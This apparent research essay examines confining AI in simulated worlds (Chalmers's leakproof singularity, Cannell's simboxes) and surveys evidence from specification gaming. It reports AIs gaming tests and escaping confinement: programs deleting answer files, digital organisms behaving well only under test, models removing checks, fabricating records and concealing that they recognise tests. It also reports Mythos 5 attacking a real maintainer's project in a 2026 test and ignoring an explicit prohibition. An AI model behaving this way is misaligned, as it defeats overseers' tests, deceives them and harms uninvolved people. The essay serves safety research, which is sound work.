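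Other organisations' results suggest that this is a realistic choice. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that people had missed for years. Google DeepMind spent four weeks verifying parts of the protocol behind the messaging app Signal, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*. Its system found no new flaws, but it correctly showed that old versions with known flaws could not be verified.

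Software is easier to model than a town because a program is already a formal object. The model can be nearly exact, and the remaining errors come mostly from the hardware and from assumptions about what attackers can do. But Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the chips that ran them.

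## Simulated societies whose members do not know they are simulated

An older group of proposals depends on keeping AIs ignorant of the real world, which Safeguarded AI does not try to do. People would raise AIs in a simulated world that contains as little information as possible about its makers. They would watch how the AIs treat each other and release only a kind that behaves well. The useful output would be evidence about the AIs' character, rather than a cure, a bridge design or a proof.

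### Chalmers's leakproof singularity

The philosopher David Chalmers presented the idea in October 2009 at the Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI. By a singularity he means a rapid rise in intelligence in which each generation of AIs designs a more intelligent one. According to The New Atlantis's report of the talk, he thought the most plausible route was simulated evolution, and that AI above the human level would probably arise in a simulated world and not in a robot. *The Leakproof Singularity and Simulation* (Wood, 2009) lists Chalmers's four rules: create AI in simulated worlds, allow no "red pills", give no external input, and go slowly. In the film *The Matrix*, a red pill lets people leave a simulated world. According to a hostile account published by IEET, a technology-ethics institute, Chalmers also suggested selecting for moral values while the AIs evolved.

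Chalmers developed the talk into a paper, *The singularity* (2010). An AI with a physical body would compete with people for space and energy and could hurt them directly. In a simulated world, it could act freely without directly affecting ours. People could study its behaviour and internal processing in many environments before giving it any access to the real world.

People can learn from a simulated world only by observing it, and Chalmers thought the danger lay there, because the observers also decide whether to let the AI out. An AI that could talk to them might offer to end disease and poverty in return for access. An AI that had only read human texts could learn enough psychology to act in ways that would persuade anyone watching to release it. To keep information from leaking in as well as out, people should not talk to the AIs, give them information about humans, or leave quirks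 in the simulated world that reveal a designer.

Chalmers doubted that even this would hold a superintelligence. The design of a world carries some information about its designers, and a superintelligence might find hints they had missed, or plan for several possible kinds of designer without evidence for any of them. He wrote that if it wants to escape, "it almost certainly will". He defended the method only for the early stages, when he thought people could reasonably expect to observe AIs for a time without giving them control over our world. If the AIs seemed helpful, people could allow limited communication, and later give them bodies and access to their own code.

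The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thought that people should never release such an AI, even if they had reason to believe it was benign. Chalmers, in *The Singularity: A Reply*, answered that somebody will probably build an unconfined AI above the human level anyway, so it would be better if the first one were benign. That is a good reason to release a benign AI, but the race to build the first one would also give people a reason to cut the observation short. Chalmers had also acknowledged that good values in an early AI might not survive in its successors. In a crisis, the early AI might have to build a more powerful one quickly, with no time to get the values right.

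### Heylighen's objection

Francis Heylighen, a cyberneticist, doubted that a mind cut off from the world could become so capable. He held that intelligence is more than information processing and depends on having a body in an environment. He also thought that values need a rich environment to develop, and that an AI without them would improve more and more slowly until it leveled off.

Chalmers replied that designers can supply whatever context values require by simulating a body, physical surroundings and a culture along with the mind. This may take more computing power than simulating a brain alone, but he saw no other difficulty.

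The reply seems right about whether a confined mind could be intelligent, but giving the mind a culture makes it harder to confine. If designers copy the culture from ours, they let in the information about humans that Chalmers wanted to keep out. If the inhabitants develop their own, the designers have to simulate a society while it develops. Chalmers expected this kind of work to be slow. His estimate of when people could emulate a human brain allowed an extra century for the brain's body and its interactions with the environment.

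The computing power required depends partly on how much physics the world needs. Chalmers suggested giving it simple physics and running the minds as separate programs, as video games do. Inhabitants who examined their own bodies would then find no brain in control, and would probably conclude, like Descartes, that mind and matter are separate. They would also find it harder to improve themselves, since they could not take their own minds apart.

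### Cannell's first proposal

*Anthropomorphic AI and Sandboxed Virtual Universes* (Cannell, 2010), a LessWrong post, proposes raising a community of AIs that rationally believe they are human. They would not want to escape, because they would not know they were confined. Operators could pause and rewind their world and listen to their thoughts. Cannell compared this to a well-designed prison, in which a few guards control many prisoners. With software that turned thoughts into searchable text, one operator could monitor a vast number of minds.

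At this stage Cannell wanted the inhabitants to do useful research, for example on faster computers, so he could not keep computers out of their world. One reader pointed out that the inhabitants might build a simulated world of their own and pass the problem on to that world's inhabitants, which would bring nobody closer to an answer. Cannell suggested making brains seem more powerful and computers weaker than they really are, so that AI would come later in the inhabitants' history, but admitted that too much of this would make their research less useful. Another reader raised the usual problem of transfer, that a cure for cancer from a world that did not match ours would probably not work here.

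Cannell also considered what the inhabitants should believe about their origins. In an atheist world, operators would remove every flaw from the simulation and intervene only in ways nobody could detect, such as through dreams. He noted that atheism would be the rational view there, even though it was false. In a theistic world, a fake god would work miracles, tell the inhabitants to get on with their work, and motivate them with heaven and hell.

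### Raising an altruist

In *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (2022), Cannell proposes a different use for simulated worlds from his earlier one, which is to test designs for AI. "LOVE" stands for learning others' values or empowerment, and a simbox is a simulation sandbox. The simbox's inhabitants would be artificial minds loosely modelled on the brain, and they would grow up without access to the internet or modern human knowledge.

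A young agent would start out selfish. Its first goal would be its own empowerment, meaning its ability to influence what happens to it. One common measure is the mutual information between its actions A and its later observations S:

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

H(S) measures how uncertain the observations are, and H(S | A) measures how uncertain they remain to someone who knows the action. Suppose an agent picks at random among four doors. It has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of empowerment if the doors lead to four different rooms, and none if they all lead to the same room, because its choice then doesn't change where it ends up.

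Cannell thinks general intelligence probably requires such a drive, since an agent with more influence can learn more and can pursue nearly any goal better. He also calls the drive obviously dangerous and says altruism must therefore replace it as the agent matures. An agent living among others must learn to predict what they want, and developers would connect these predictions to the agent's own goal. It would then pursue what the others want or, more simply, their empowerment.

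The developers would first have to find the circuit that represents other agents' wants among billions of artificial neurons, in a mind that wires itself as it learns. Cannell thinks evolution solved this problem with crude detectors. Babies are born with a face detector that responds to a pattern little more detailed than a smiley face. It is active at the same moments as the much better face circuit that develops later, which helps the older part of the brain find the newer circuit and connect to it. Developers could train one agent, locate its circuit for other agents' wants with debugging tools, and build a pruned copy into later agents as their detector. They would also have to choose when altruism takes over, because too early a change may keep the agent from ever learning to understand others, and too late a change may come when the agent is already powerful and selfish.

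Nobody had built such an agent at full scale, and Cannell called it a design sketch. McCluskey's *Blog post review* (2022) found this part less convincing than the simbox itself, because evolution may have spent half a billion years finding the right instincts, and finding substitutes by trial and error might take too many simulations to be practical. McCluskey also worried that an AI with human-style altruism would want to appear altruistic as well as to help. Such an AI might fill the world with beings that look like empowered humans but lack something important inside.

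### The choice between power and other people

The simplest simbox would be a text adventure, later ones would resemble the building game Minecraft, and the most advanced would be detailed fantasy worlds. Magic would replace technology, so people could see how agents handle a doomsday weapon without letting the agents invent computers.

In the final tests, one agent would acquire enough magic to decide everyone's fate. It could either die to bring all the others back to life and give them lasting power, or rule the world permanently and leave them dead. Cannell regards this as a stand-in for the choice that a superintelligence may one day make about humanity.

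He defines alignment as the degree to which an agent steers the world where others would steer it if they could, and suggests thinking of a sum of products. If u₁ and u₂ are the winner's scores for the two outcomes, and v₁ and v₂ are the others' scores, a simple version is

alignment = u₁v₁ + u₂v₂

Suppose the others give +1 to resurrection and −1 to the winner's rule. A winner who agrees with them has an alignment of 1 + 1 = 2, while one with the opposite preferences has −2.

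Panels of human judges would score the agents on many choices, and narrow AIs would learn to predict the judges' ratings. Operators could also copy the losers out of several finished worlds and ask them which winner's world they would like to live in. Cannell compares this to the VCG mechanism in economics, which measures a decision by how much better or worse off it leaves everyone else.

The agents never see their scores, so they cannot learn to please the judges. But the developers keep the designs that score best. Over many rounds, this favours designs that look altruistic to the judges. Armstrong had the same worry about repeatedly correcting the sealed room.

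### An audience spoils the test

Cannell dropped the idea of motivating agents with heaven and hell, because a selfish agent that expects a reward for kindness has a reason to be kind. Suppose it values ruling the world at V, and believes with probability p that a god will reward self-sacrifice with something worth R. It will sacrifice itself if

pR > V

An agent that thinks heaven is a thousand times as good as ruling would give up the chance to rule if it thought doing so gave it slightly more than a 0.1 per cent chance of heaven. The judges would give this agent full marks, but an agent of the same design raised without a belief in heaven would take power.

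Cannell therefore says the larger challenge is designing worlds without religions that judge people by how they treat others. He cites Confucianism and some Greek philosophy as reasons to hope this is possible. A religion that rewards something unrelated to how people treat others would also work, and he mentions the Aztecs, for whom the afterlife depended largely on how a person died. Operators could instead inspect an agent's mind for its real motives, but he thinks doing this for every important decision may take too many resources.

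He is much less worried that the inhabitants will discover the computer, because they would have no concept of computation or simulation. Someone with Einstein's gifts who was raised in a village around 400 BCE might at best become a philosopher like Plato, and would more likely become a farmer. An agent that grew up in a cartoon world would have no more reason to believe in our world than we have for believing in one with four spatial dimensions.

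This is a good argument that agents won't escape, at least if they are near the human level, since it is hard to manipulate operators or attack a computer without knowing that either exists. It is a much weaker argument that the test will work, because an agent can suspect that it is being watched and judged without having heard of computers. Cannell observes that people have repeatedly come to believe in divine judgement. By the calculation above, even a faint suspicion may be enough to make a selfish agent behave well.

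### What the inhabitants could work out

Readers of *Anthropomorphic AI and Sandboxed Virtual Universes* doubted that the illusion would last. One asked whether a group of ten-year-olds could fool a brilliant adult manipulator in a similar way. The same reader thought that only a world grown from very simple rules could seem undesigned, that simulating one from its beginning until a civilisation arose would take too much computing, and that the inhabitants would find traces of any shortcuts.

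Cannell replied that designers could take their rules from known physics and start the world only a few generations back. The inhabitants' senses would develop to fit the patterns of that world, so they would not notice approximations that might seem odd to us. He asked how the reader could be sure they were not living in a simulation. The reader was sure only that nobody less intelligent than they were had written such a simulation, then admitted that this assumed computing power was costly to whoever wrote it.

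A commenter on Wood's post argued that a world complex enough to produce an AI would need constant maintenance from outside, and that ordinary programs have often detected that they were running on a virtual machine. Cannell's low-tech worlds make such detection harder, but the operators would still have to repair faults without the repairs looking like miracles.

Inhabitants who did know about computers would have another reason to suspect they were simulated. The philosopher Jesse Prinz (2013) used Chalmers's plan to argue that we are probably simulated ourselves. He reasoned that if creating simulated worlds is a step on the way to superintelligence, superintelligent beings have probably created many of them. He thought our makers would probably destroy us before we could threaten them. Chalmers answered that scientists would leave most simulations running unobserved, perhaps millions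 at a time, and collect statistics at the end. He thought such simulations would put their makers in little danger, because observation carries the greatest risk of leaks. Cannell's judges would give up some of that protection whenever they read an agent's thoughts during a run.

Cannell concedes that a superintelligence might work out the rough shape of the outside world from one short life, but he thinks it would need about as much computing power as our whole civilisation, and that operators would notice. His argument assumes that intelligence will continue to require a lot of computing power. A reader of McCluskey's review objected that an AI much better at programming than people could probably get far more intelligence out of the same hardware.

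### Releasing the design

The agents in a simbox would normally live and die there. Cannell would let a tested agent out only if the expected benefit justified the risk. People would keep the scores and use the most successful design to train a new AI in the real world. Training a new AI has a safety advantage, because an agent that behaved well only to get out would gain nothing unless it also cared about later copies of its design. It also helps with an objection from a reader of Wood's post, who expected AIs raised in confinement to see people as their jailers. The new AI would never have been confined, although it could read about what happened to the others.

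Armstrong opposed releasing an AI that had behaved well in the sealed room because it had nothing to gain from power while it was there. That reason applies only partly to Cannell's proposal, which includes a final test of whether the agent takes power when offered it.

But an AI's behaviour after one upbringing may be weak evidence of how it would behave after another. Suppose AIs of one design choose well in 100 independent worlds. Since 0.97¹⁰⁰ is about 0.05, people could be roughly 95 per cent confident that the design fails in fewer than 3 per cent of such worlds. A 3 per cent chance of disaster is still very high, and the figure covers only worlds like those in the test, whereas the released AI would grow up with the internet, knowing about computers, money and people who might switch it off.

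Cannell's own theory makes this a serious problem. He argues that the training environment shapes a mind more than its initial design does, and he accepts that a design can be harmless in a simbox and completely unsafe if people train it on the internet. He proposes running many tests, in worlds of increasing complexity, to work out how altruism changes as agents become more capable. The tests might reveal a trend, but people would still have to extrapolate it to a kind of upbringing they had deliberately excluded from every test.

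### What a small world can measure

McCluskey thought a simulated village would probably be enough to expose many kinds of psychopath, but that people would need a larger society to see how an agent treats outsiders. An agent in a world with few resources might also seem less ambitious than it would be in ours. If designers make the world look as large as ours, the agent may try to build a planet-sized computer and find that the computer doesn't work.

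Cannell replied that the physics of his worlds would not support computers at all, so most of the computation would go to simulating minds. Programmers can already generate enormous game worlds with little computation and fill them with simple scripted characters. But such a world may be a poor test of how an agent treats beings with wishes of their own, because an agent clever enough to notice that most of its neighbours have no wishes might reasonably stop caring about them.

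Self-improvement is harder still to test. One reader of *LOVE in a simbox* asked how the operators would simulate an agent that brews a potion to make itself twice as intelligent. The agent would probably already be using nearly all their computing power, and if they knew of a better way for it to think, they would have built it in from the start. Cannell replied that the brain is already close to the limit of efficiency, so there is little left to discover, and that operators could upgrade agents in the middle of a run whenever researchers found something new. If he is wrong about the brain, the test would miss the kind of self-improvement that worries people most.

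### The price of ignorance

The same reader thought the proposal would be far too expensive. Developers train language models cheaply because people have already written the text. In a simbox, the inhabitants would have to produce their own culture, so the cost would be closer to simulating a civilisation than to training one AI.

Cannell expected each design to need about 20 years of experience, which a hundred copies could gain in about ten weeks by living in parallel and pooling what they learned. He estimated that the computing for one such training run would cost under $10 million. If developers need N training runs to perfect a design anyway, they can do all of them in simboxes and then add one in the real world, for a total of N + 1. When N is 20, the extra run adds 5 per cent.

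These figures depend on AIs learning as efficiently as people do. Cannell estimated that the language model GPT-3 took in the equivalent of 5,000 years of human experience. If AIs needed that much, a hundred copies would take 50 years instead of ten weeks. His example of efficient learning was a program that became expert at Minecraft after the equivalent of ten years of play. But it had learned mostly from videos of human players, whose knowledge came from outside the game.

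Writers could supply the simulated world with books and legends, and Cannell expected language models to help them. But those models are trained on human writing, in which simulated worlds and rebellious machines are common themes. Even his simplest simbox, the text adventure, uses a language model to describe the world to its inhabitants, so somebody would have to check the descriptions for these themes.

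### Models that already know

Another reader expected developers to train powerful AIs on huge collections of human text whatever Cannell advised, and guessed that containment would fail when an AI persuaded someone in the laboratory to connect it to the internet. Cannell agreed that such an AI could be very hard to contain, but he saw this as an argument for his proposal, because people cannot safely test an AI they cannot contain. He said developers should change course if they were on the wrong one.

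In 2022 Cannell thought that transformers, the type of network behind language models, were unlikely to lead to general intelligence in their existing form. But the leading AIs of 2026 include models trained on human writing, such as Claude. They have learned from it about people, computers and safety tests, and they sometimes recognise when they are being tested. Giving such a model a part in a fantasy world does not remove this knowledge. Developers could still train a separate system from scratch, but its good behaviour would be evidence about that system, not about the models people use.

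### What the makers owe

In 2010 a reader told Cannell that he was proposing to put "an entire civilization into a jar" for economic gain, and Cannell replied that he hadn't considered the moral implications. Chalmers had considered them in *The singularity*, where he wrote that if the AIs are conscious, switching off their world would be a form of genocide. He suggested that people slow the simulation down instead and work on other AIs in the meantime. The inhabitants would presumably notice nothing, since their thoughts would slow down too.

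Cannell later argued that makers should treat simulated minds as they would want to be treated if they were simulated, as far as the danger from selfish AI allows. He thought that danger was more urgent for now, but proposed some easy concessions, such as that makers might avoid or fake some of the pain. He doubted that an intelligent agent needs to suffer as intensely as humans, whose suffering can drive them to suicide, because an agent that wanted only empowerment would never choose death.

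Makers could also save every agent of moral worth and revive it later. Cannell estimated that storing one mind would cost about $100 a year. Running it might eventually take only 10 watts, about as much as a brain uses, which would cost about $10 a year in electricity. Running 100 billion minds would then cost $1 trillion a year, roughly 1 per cent of the world's output. The estimate leaves out the hardware and assumes that computers will become as efficient as brains, so it is a hope about the distant future. Until then, the saved minds would depend on somebody continuing to pay for storage.

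Another concern is whether the makers wrong the inhabitants by deceiving them. In *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*, Chalmers argues that people in a perfect simulation would have mostly true beliefs, and that their lives could be roughly as good as lives outside one. On this view, simulating the inhabitants' world does not in itself wrong them. But Chalmers's argument does not excuse also giving them a false religion, chosen so that the test gives a clear result, as Cannell is willing to do.

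The agents that fail are in the worst position. Cannell expects nobody to want to give resources to a completely selfish mind, so a winner that chose to rule would probably stay in storage, even though its makers had given it a drive for power, raised it in a harsh world and then offered it everything.

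## What tests in simulated worlds have shown

Nobody has built Cannell's simulated societies or Armstrong's sealed room, but researchers have run programs in simpler simulated worlds for more than thirty years. Their experiments provide evidence about two assumptions. The proposals assume that people will notice and correct whatever goes wrong in the simulated world, and some also assume that good behaviour there predicts good behaviour elsewhere.

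### Faults in simulated physics

In 1994 Karl Sims used an evolutionary algorithm to design virtual creatures made of connected blocks, with small neural networks driving their joints. He scored them on their average speed over ten simulated seconds and hoped they would evolve legs or snake-like movement. Instead, they evolved into tall, stiff towers that fell over, some with a somersault, and scored well because falling made them move fast. Sims fixed the problem by letting each creature settle before the scoring began. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) includes this among 32 such stories.

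The towers were an unintended solution that broke no law of physics, since real towers fall over too. Other creatures exploited the implementation. Sims's simulator first used the Euler method, which treats speed and force as constant during each short time step. This works well for slow movement, but creatures that twitched small body parts very quickly gained energy from nowhere and shot through the water. For a part that swings back and forth like a weight on a spring, each step multiplies the energy by

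1 + (ωΔt)²

where ω measures how fast it swings and Δt is the length of the step. If ωΔt is 0.01, a hundred steps add about 1 per cent to the energy. If it is 0.1, a hundred steps multiply the energy by 2.7.

Nick Cheney and colleagues had a similar problem with soft robots. To save computing time, their simulator used longer time steps for creatures with fewer cells. Evolution produced creatures with only a few cells, whose undersides sank into the ground between steps. The simulator then pushed them back out, and the repeated pushes made them vibrate and drift quickly across the ground.

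In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved software to control the cable that stops an aircraft landing on a carrier. He expected slow progress, but the software almost immediately got near-perfect scores, even for heavy bombers. It was applying a force so large that the number didn't fit in the computer's memory and rolled over to zero, like a car's mileage counter, so the simulator recorded no strain on the aircraft or its pilot.

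None of these creatures and programs had any concept of a computer. tailcalled's argument that an AI cannot escape a box it does not know about therefore needs qualifying. A search can exploit a fault in the box without representing it as a fault, as long as it tries something that happens to raise its score. If an agent in one of Cannell's fantasy worlds found that a certain gesture made food appear, it might call this magic and keep using it.

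In most of these cases the effect stayed inside the simulator. An exception was a 1997 student competition in which programs played five-in-a-row on an infinite board. One evolved program won many games by opening with a move extremely far away. The move was legal and useless, but opposing programs expanded their stored board to include it, ran out of memory and crashed. In another experiment, an algorithm for repairing software scored each candidate by comparing its output with files containing the right answers. One candidate deleted the files, and the scoring program then gave full marks to every candidate. In both cases the score depended on what happened on real computers. A goal defined over the model of the game, such as getting five in a row against every possible reply, would have given the distant move no value.

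Correction usually worked, though not always quickly. When William Punch used evolution to look for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, the search put all the atoms at the same point, which the physicists' model did not rule out. The physicists corrected the model, but the next result broke another physical law, and they ended the collaboration. Armstrong expects a few rounds of correction to be enough for a simulated patient, although a patient would be far more complicated than a cluster of carbon atoms.

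The collection probably makes faults look easier to notice than they are, because Lehman and colleagues chose their stories from 90 submissions, and nobody could submit a fault they had missed. Feldt became suspicious because his scores were too good. If the overflow had improved them by only 5 per cent, he might have published the design.

Recent AI systems also exploit faulty tests. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a cybersecurity test that a configuration mistake had made impossible to solve. The model tried so persistently to cheat that it set off a security alert. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that OpenAI's audits found models that removed checks blocking their progress and others that fabricated records. Removing a check is similar to deleting the file with the answers, but a language model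 can read the check and work out what removing it will do.

### The circuit that became a radio

Simulated physics has faults, but they are at least in the code, where people can look for them. Real hardware offers a search many more opportunities. Paul Layzell wanted a circuit that would produce a steady 25 kHz signal without the capacitors that usually set the timing. He connected ten transistors to a board of programmable switches and let an evolutionary algorithm set the switches. Each candidate was a real circuit, and instruments measured its output. Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, give the score of a candidate with a frequency f above 60 Hz as

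a + k(f₁/f₂)(F − |F − f|)

Here a is the strength of the output, k is a constant, F is the target frequency, and f₁ and f₂ are the lowest and highest of 20 readings taken over two milliseconds. The ratio f₁/f₂ rewards a steady frequency, and the last factor rewards one close to the target. The formula also rewards a strong output, even if it is only noise. Layzell found this necessary because a random network of transistors almost never oscillates, so the search would otherwise have had nothing to start from.

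Half of the 20 runs produced a working oscillator within 1 per cent of the target frequency. But some circuits scored well without oscillating steadily. They used copper tracks on the board as an aerial and amplified radio signals from computers in the laboratory. The signals stayed stable enough for two milliseconds to earn a good score. Nobody had supplied a radio receiver or considered radio waves part of the problem.

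Other circuits relied on equipment elsewhere in the room. Some worked only while the oscilloscope that measured them was plugged in, because it gave the current a path to earth. Some oscillators stopped when someone disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby bench, despite good power supplies and filtering. When Layzell replaced the transistors in one oscillator with nominally identical ones, its frequency changed by as much as 30 per cent.

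Layzell's search found the radio signals because every candidate circuit was a physical object, and anything in the laboratory that affected a circuit could affect its score. In a simulation, a programmer must write down each influence and how the circuit responds to it. A programmer simulating an oscillator would have no reason to include the office computers or to treat the copper tracks as an aerial. Bird and Layzell conclude that simulating the evolution of a truly new sensor is practically impossible, since the programmer has already listed everything that can be sensed.

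People can correct a simulation once they know what it leaves out. The circuit that needed an oscilloscope also worked in a simulation that represented the oscilloscope as a resistance. But when Layzell simulated the oscillators with all the stray capacitance he expected, they did not oscillate, and he never fully worked out how the real ones did.

The radio supports the case for confinement in one respect, because no circuit can pick up radio waves in a simulated world that has none. But real radio waves still reach the computer running that world. An AI in a simulator has much less control over its hardware than Layzell's search had. It cannot rewire the processor, and engineers design digital chips to withstand small electrical disturbances, although RowHammer shows that this protection is incomplete.

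The radio also illustrates why it is difficult to transfer a design from simulation to real hardware, a problem robot builders face whenever they train a controller in simulation. They commonly vary friction, weight and delays at random during training so that the controller cannot rely on one value of each. This helps with the quantities that designers choose to vary, but varying friction would not necessarily have stopped Cheney's vibrating robots, which depended on the length of the time step. Similarly, Layzell could not have discovered the soldering iron's effect by varying transistor properties.

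### Toy problems that fail cheaply

A small simulated world can show how a certain kind of failure comes about, even if it doesn't resemble the real world. In September 2015, a month after he posted the sealed-room proposal, Armstrong described a toy problem in which a program moves six blocks around a grid of five by seven squares. The program may earn a reward for pushing a block into a hole, and people want it to push in only one. A camera watches the bottom row and ends the run when a block goes in. The program can do better by parking a block in front of the camera and then pushing in several others, since each one is another chance of a reward. If each block had a 50 per cent chance of earning the reward, pushing in three would raise the chance of success to 87.5 per cent.

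*AI Risk Demos* reports that a simple learning program discovered the trick after perhaps 100,000 trials. That program has no model of the grid and only repeats what has worked before, so a person watching it would have plenty of time to notice and intervene. A planner that searches possible moves in a model of the grid could find the trick before moving at all, and watching its behavior would then give no warning.

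More search can also change a planner's behaviour abruptly. *AI Risk Demos* suggests that a planner might usually choose an acceptable plan when it can examine 1,000 possibilities and a bad one at 10,000. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, designed more elaborate versions in which the program can crush a supervisor who stands in the grid. A planner whose model leaves out what the supervisor does has no reason to crush anyone, so it seems safe and useful. A planner with a better model finds that the supervisor is in the way, which gives it a reason to crush them. Cannell's plan to test agents that know nothing of the outside world faces the same difficulty.

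In 2017, the AI company DeepMind built nine simulated worlds, each with two scores (Leike, Krakovna and Orseau, 2017, *Specifying AI safety problems in simple environments*). The first is the reward, which the program sees and tries to maximise. The second is hidden from the program and measures whether it also behaved safely.

In one world, the shortest way to the goal crosses a tile that has a 50% chance of stopping the program for the rest of the run. A detour crosses a button that disables the tile. The program is supposed to take the short route and accept the interruptions, but it earns more reward on average by pressing the button. Suppose the goal is worth 50 points, each step subtracts one, and a stopped run scores zero. If the short route takes six steps and the detour ten, the short route averages 22 points and the detour earns 40.

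Leike and colleagues tested two leading learning programs of the time, A2C and Rainbow. A2C learned to press the button, while Rainbow went straight to the goal. Both faced the same rewards, so the difference came from how they learned. This supports the earlier worry about trained AIs in the sealed room, since people who know exactly what a program was rewarded for may still not know what it will do.

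Both programs failed the other two tests that Leike and colleagues describe. In one, they pushed a box into a corner from which nobody could retrieve it, although a slightly longer route would have avoided this. In the other, they learned to walk past a pool of lava but could not adapt when the lava moved by one row. Leike and colleagues found these results unsurprising, because nobody had designed the programs to be safe. The tests were valuable because they made the failures easy to reproduce, so researchers could try out remedies. Passing all nine tests would have been only weak evidence that a program was safe, because there are many other ways to fail.

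### Organisms that played dead

A hidden score works only if the program cannot tell when people are measuring it. Lehman and colleagues describe an early case in which this condition failed. Charles Ofria was studying how digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves, cope with high mutation rates, and he wanted to stop them from evolving to replicate faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, measured the mutant in a separate test environment and deleted it if it replicated faster than its parent.

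Replication rates stayed constant for a while and then began to rise. Ofria found that the test environment always gave the organisms the same inputs, and that the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs. He changed the test to use random inputs like those in the main environment. Organisms then evolved that only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their replication. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50 per cent chance of passing the test and could still outpace its rivals afterwards.

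Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication in the main environment and deleting any organism that replicated faster than its ancestors there. His organisms behaved differently in tests only because his system had deleted those that didn't, not because they understood what a test was. Developers who repeatedly discard AIs that fail a safety test apply similar pressure, and an AI that knows what a safety test is should need far fewer rounds to start behaving differently when tested.

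### Recognising a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that its situation is probably a test. Researchers usually measure it by reading the model's written reasoning during the task, or by asking the model afterwards what the task was for. These methods can give very different results. *Evaluation Awareness*, an overview from the AI policy institute IAPS, cites UK AISI tests in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 per cent of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3 per cent of interactions. For the previous model, the figures were 72 and 11 per cent.

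This makes it hard to correct test results by discarding the runs in which a model mentions being tested. If Opus 4.6 recognised the test in 80 of 100 runs and mentioned it in about two of them, discarding those two would leave 98 runs, including 78 in which the model recognised the test. The problem may be smaller than this, because a model that identifies a test when asked may not have thought about it while working.

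Models sometimes consider, unprompted, whether they are being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports awareness of being tested in 1 to 2 per cent of cases for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6 per cent for later experimental models. Some models reasoned about what the grader wanted and searched for the file containing the grading program. Anthropic acknowledged in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 showed significant awareness of being tested and did not always put it into words.

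The best comparison with real use comes from a study that Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of OpenAI published on 3 November 2026. They gave six models a safety test called "Respecting warnings" and looked for similar situations in anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. According to Infobae, the models wrote that they were being tested in 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of test runs, and wrongly wrote the same in 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of real cases.

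Infobae lists clues OpenAI found, including made-up data, obstacles that look designed to provoke a certain reaction, and inconsistent results from simulated tools. OpenAI says that a setting one generation of models accepts as real may look artificial to the next. Chalmers had warned in 2010 that quirks in a simulated world might reveal its designer. A model that has read about safety tests may be able to recognize one from an implausible error message alone.

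### Acting differently because of it

A model could recognise every test and still behave as it would elsewhere. Researchers can check whether awareness of being tested affects behaviour by changing that awareness and keeping the rest of the situation the same. Hobbhahn reports that removing a model's awareness of being tested increased covert harmful behaviour and that adding awareness reduced it. This is much better evidence of an effect than a correlation, which might arise because more capable models are both better at recognising tests and better behaved.

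*Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, describes an experiment in which researchers suppressed the model's internal representations of being tested or monitored. The model then cooperated more with people trying to misuse it, but the change had little effect on deception or the pursuit of power. Even then, it misbehaved less than two unmodified earlier Claude models.

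To see how much this could distort a test, let r be the share of runs in which a model recognises the test, p₁ its failure rate in those runs and p₀ its failure rate in the others. The test then shows a failure rate of

rp₁ + (1 − r)p₀

Suppose the model fails 10 per cent of the time when it suspects nothing and never when it suspects a test. If it recognises 80 per cent of tests, its failure rate in tests will be 2 per cent. If it suspects a test in 10 per cent of real cases, its failure rate in real use will be 9 per cent.

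Hsu and Arnesen found a gap in the opposite direction. All six models respected warnings less often in the test than in real use, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points. The most important factor was what a model thought the test was for. Models succeeded 61.3 per cent of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8 per cent of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material they were reading. Presumably they mistook genuine warnings for malicious instructions and ignored them.

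Hsu and Arnesen say that they could match tests with real cases only roughly and that six models are too few for firm conclusions. But their result is enough to show that developers cannot simply mark down a model's score on the assumption that it behaves better in tests, because a model that misjudges a test's purpose may behave worse.

### A real target and a simulated one

In July 2026, during a UK AISI cybersecurity test, Mythos 5 tried to attack a real software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. The test took place on a simulated network, but UK AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. The attack did no real-world harm, according to UK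 AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026).

Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as simulated. If that was an honest mistake, better information should have prevented the attack. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this for UK AISI by replaying the incident in a simulation with no internet access. They stopped the record just before the attack, took the summary that Mythos 5 would normally use to keep track of a long task, and added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test, or that the internet was real. In some runs Mythos 5 continued the task from the edited summary, and in others they asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

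The added information changed Mythos 5's answers but not its actions. After about four additions, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. With all 16, it still attacked in every run. When Järviniemi and colleagues also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 runs (12 per cent). The explicit prohibition greatly reduced the attacks, which the information alone had not done, but 12 per cent is still a high rate for violating a direct instruction.

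In Anthropic's own replay, Mythos 5 started the attack in 83 per cent of runs that began from one point in the record, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models, according to Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. But Järviniemi and colleagues found the gap between answers and actions in other models too. Six of the seven they tested in their replay frequently attacked in circumstances where they answered, when asked, that an attack would cause real harm.

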